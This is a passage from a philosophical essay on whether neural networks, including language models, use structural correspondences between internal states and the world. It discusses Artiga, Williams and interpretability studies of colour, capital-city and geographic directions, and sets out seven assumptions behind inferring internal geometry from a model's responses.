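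Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells fire when the animal is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles a map. If the rat uses this map, distorting the pattern after the rat has learned a maze should make it worse at finding food, in proportion to the distortion. To the objection that the map's structure alone explains the rat's behaviour, without resemblance, they reply that the structure explains where the rat goes but not whether it succeeds. If the maze changed in the same way as the map, the rat would still find the food.

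A thermostat, by contrast, makes no use of the relations between its states. Its metal strip bends further as the temperature changes, so the order of its shapes matches the order of the temperatures. But the thermostat would still work if the strip's shape at 33 °C were closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, provided that each shape occurred at the right temperature and switched the heating correctly.

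A trained network can work like the thermostat on its training inputs. Each activation vector only has to lead to the right response, wherever the other vectors lie, as in the encryption example. But a kernel learner's response to a new colour patch depends on the dot products between that patch and the training patches, so changing those relations changes how it generalises. Generalisation is therefore a better test of whether a network uses its internal relations than performance on the training set.

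Even a smooth generalisation gradient doesn't settle whether a network uses relations between its internal states. Shea points out that a system can respond systematically to a graded state without using any such relation. Suppose one unit's activation rises with brightness and the readout doubles it. The responses to new brightness levels will be orderly, but the network never compares two levels. An image classifier usually processes one image at a time, so only the experimenter computes the distance between two images. Training the network on one input does involve a relation, because the effect on a test input depends directly on a dot product between the two inputs' gradients.

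### How much use is enough?

Artiga doubts that appealing to "use" is enough, and argues this by considering increasingly strict definitions of it. The weakest requires only that the correspondence help explain why each state occurs at the right time. A cricket's cell that detects a bat's ultrasound meets this definition because its two states, on and off, match the presence and absence of the sound.

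A stricter definition requires the system to use the relation between the states. The cricket's cell fails this definition, because the cricket would escape just as well if the cell's firing rate when on were 100 times its rate when off, instead of 50 times. Part of the visual cortex may fail too. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, but one hypothesis is that this layout serves only to save energy by keeping connections short. If so, moving the cells without changing their connections would do no harm.

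Simple associative learning passes this stricter test, although few philosophers would call it a map. Artiga imagines a child who paints a garden's flowers pink, so that the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar. Bees near a sunflower field learn to associate yellow with nectar. The second group's association matches a lasting connection in the world, and those bees find food more reliably once the paint is gone.

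We could also require some part of the system to be sensitive to the relation, or to perform mathematical operations on the states. Artiga worries that these additions may then explain what the correspondence was supposed to explain. Artiga also says that researchers still have to show that a network does worse when they weaken the match between relations but leave each state's own correspondence intact, and allows that this may be possible. For anyone studying neural networks, this practical demand matters more than the dispute over definitions.

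### Do language models use such a match?

Many large language models learn only from text, which makes them a difficult case. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a structural correspondence could still make their internal states represent the world, and not just words.

Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise" produce activations whose similarities modestly match those of the colours themselves. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in activation space that follow the order of historical events. Williams warns that either match could be a coincidence or a side effect of a match with something else. For example, people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model that tracks only those contexts would still arrange the words in a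 way that resembles colour space.

Williams divides the question of use into two parts. The first is whether later processing is sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and some mapping might match these differences to relations in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the colour of its neurons. The second is whether the model's success depends on its match with a particular structure outside it. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's processing were sensitive to those internal distances, its success would not depend on the asteroids.

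On sensitivity, Williams cites a 2024 study in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models answer questions about capital cities by adding a particular vector to their activations. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" when the researchers added it during a different question, though the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases for capital cities. Williams speculates that a model might calculate the offset between "France" and "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". This would be a clear case of using a relation between two internal states.

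Whether a match contributes to success depends on what the model is supposed to do. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would still predict the most likely next word. Williams proposes that what counts as success depends on how the model was trained. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Later training on human ratings can reward honest and helpful answers, which gives the model a task that involves the world. But raters can only reward answers they believe, and most of them would approve of "Warsaw" here. Their feedback therefore connects the model to the facts less directly than Williams's contrast suggests.

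The two standards don't determine which structure the model uses internally. A model trained only to predict text might still work out the real capital as an intermediate step. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting a layer's geometry to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. The two can differ because texts may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Better performance would mean more accurate text prediction for a model with only pre-training, and more truthful answers for one trained on ratings.

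Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They located directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then moved the activations for city names towards or away from the correct coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had only been trained to predict text. They also didn't test a rival arrangement based on word use. The study is good evidence that these directions affect the answers, but it doesn't show which outside structure makes them useful.

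### What the inference assumes

Inferring distances inside a network from a pattern of responses depends on seven assumptions. Each can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

**The response must fall steadily with a single distance.** Shepard plotted generalisation against distances in whichever space made the relation most nearly steady, so his plots can't fully test this condition. Three lessons can test it before any fitting. Suppose a lesson on A affects B more than C, a lesson on B affects C more than A, and a lesson on C affects A more than B. Then A would have to be closer to B than to C, B closer to C than to A, and C closer to A than to B, which is impossible for any set of distances.

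**The distance must be measured in a layer that the response depends on.** To test whether the response depends on a layer, a researcher has to alter that layer's activations. After the lesson on green, the colour network responded with 0.82 to yellow-green and 0.06 to red. If we move yellow-green's activation vector halfway to red's, the response should fall to 0.44. The control is a shift of the same size in a random direction. Steering a model along a persona direction is a related test, but it shows only that the direction affects the response, not that distances between prompts do.

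**Equal internal distances should have equal effects on the response**, wherever the items lie and in whichever direction they differ. The colour network with readout weights (0, 1, 0) fails this condition because only shifts in its middle unit change the response. A researcher can test the condition by shifting the internal representations of several items by the same small amount in several directions and comparing the effects. If the effects depend on the direction but not on the item, weighting each direction by its effect gives a distance that the responses can reflect.

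**The distances behave as a metric.** In a metric, an item is at distance zero only from itself, the distance between two items is the same in both directions, and no detour is shorter than the direct route. The asymmetries Tversky found in similarity judgements violate the second condition. The correlation distances for the three colour patches violate the third, because yellow-green is 2.00 from red directly but only 0.11 + 1.85 = 1.96 by way of green.

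Applying the detour test to similarities recovered from responses requires assuming a curve that relates similarity to distance. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, the similarity of A and C must be at least the similarity of A and B times that of B and C. Similarities of 0.5 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and 0.1 for A and C fail the test, because 0.1 is less than 0.25. The same values might pass under a different curve.

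**The test items must vary along the dimensions the network uses.** We can't learn how a network represents brightness from patches that differ only in hue. There must also be enough items, because any three points lie in a plane, however many dimensions the network uses. To test the map, a researcher can add items that vary in a new way and check whether it still predicts the responses. If it doesn't, the map left out a dimension.

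The inference assumes that measuring the similarity structure does not change it, but training can reshape the similarities it is meant to reveal. One check is to restore the original weights and repeat the training at half the strength. If every response changes about half as much as before, the original training was probably weak enough not to reshape the similarities. When the evidence comes from questions to a language model, asking each question in a fresh conversation prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones.

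**No other process produces the response.** Step-by-step reasoning or counts of word sequences can also produce an orderly curve, without any matching distances inside the network. A researcher can run the same test on a system that lacks the supposed structure, as Kodner and Gupta did, and look for a result that system can't reproduce. The test is especially useful on items for which the rival explanations predict different responses. Canberra and Sydney can separate knowledge of capitals from habits of word use, but Paris can't, because it is both the capital of France and the city that texts mention most often with France.

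### Four conclusions of increasing strength

How many of these assumptions a researcher needs depends on the conclusion.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The network treats two inputs alike | Test items that vary in the relevant ways, and a measurement that doesn't change the network's behaviour |
| Some internal state has this structure | The same, plus a steady fall with one distance, distances that form a metric, and no other process behind the response |
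| A given layer has this geometry | All seven assumptions |
| The geometry represents structure in the world | Evidence for the geometry, a match with the world, and evidence that the network's success depends on that match |

The conclusion that a network treats two inputs alike is about behaviour, so it holds even if the network reasons in steps or relies on repeated words. It applies only to the kind of response the experimenter measured. For example, a network may give two photographs the same label but describe them differently.

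The claim that some internal state has the structure is stronger, but it is almost empty if the output layer counts as an internal state, since the values there match the responses because they produce them. The claim becomes informative when the same space also predicts responses that were not used to construct it, such as how new learning generalises to other items. Even then, the structure may lie in the weights, as it did in the kernel learner that ranked seven items.

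The identifiability results most threaten the conclusion that a particular layer has a particular geometry. Without access to the weights, a researcher has to use knowledge of how the network learned to rule out other geometries. Someone who has the weights can measure the distances directly, and needs the assumptions only to claim that the network's responses reflect them.

Supporting the claim about the world requires evidence from the world as well as from the model's behaviour and activations. But the claim doesn't always require a complete geometry. Lee and Calder note that a correspondence only has to be as strong as the task requires. To identify which of two countries has more people, a model has to represent their order by population but not the size of the gap between them.

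Qwen3-32B's direct answers about such familiar orders depend on its rank direction, but this doesn't show whether the direction represents the countries' populations or how texts usually rank the countries. To find out, researchers could apply Williams's comparison to countries that texts often rank wrongly.
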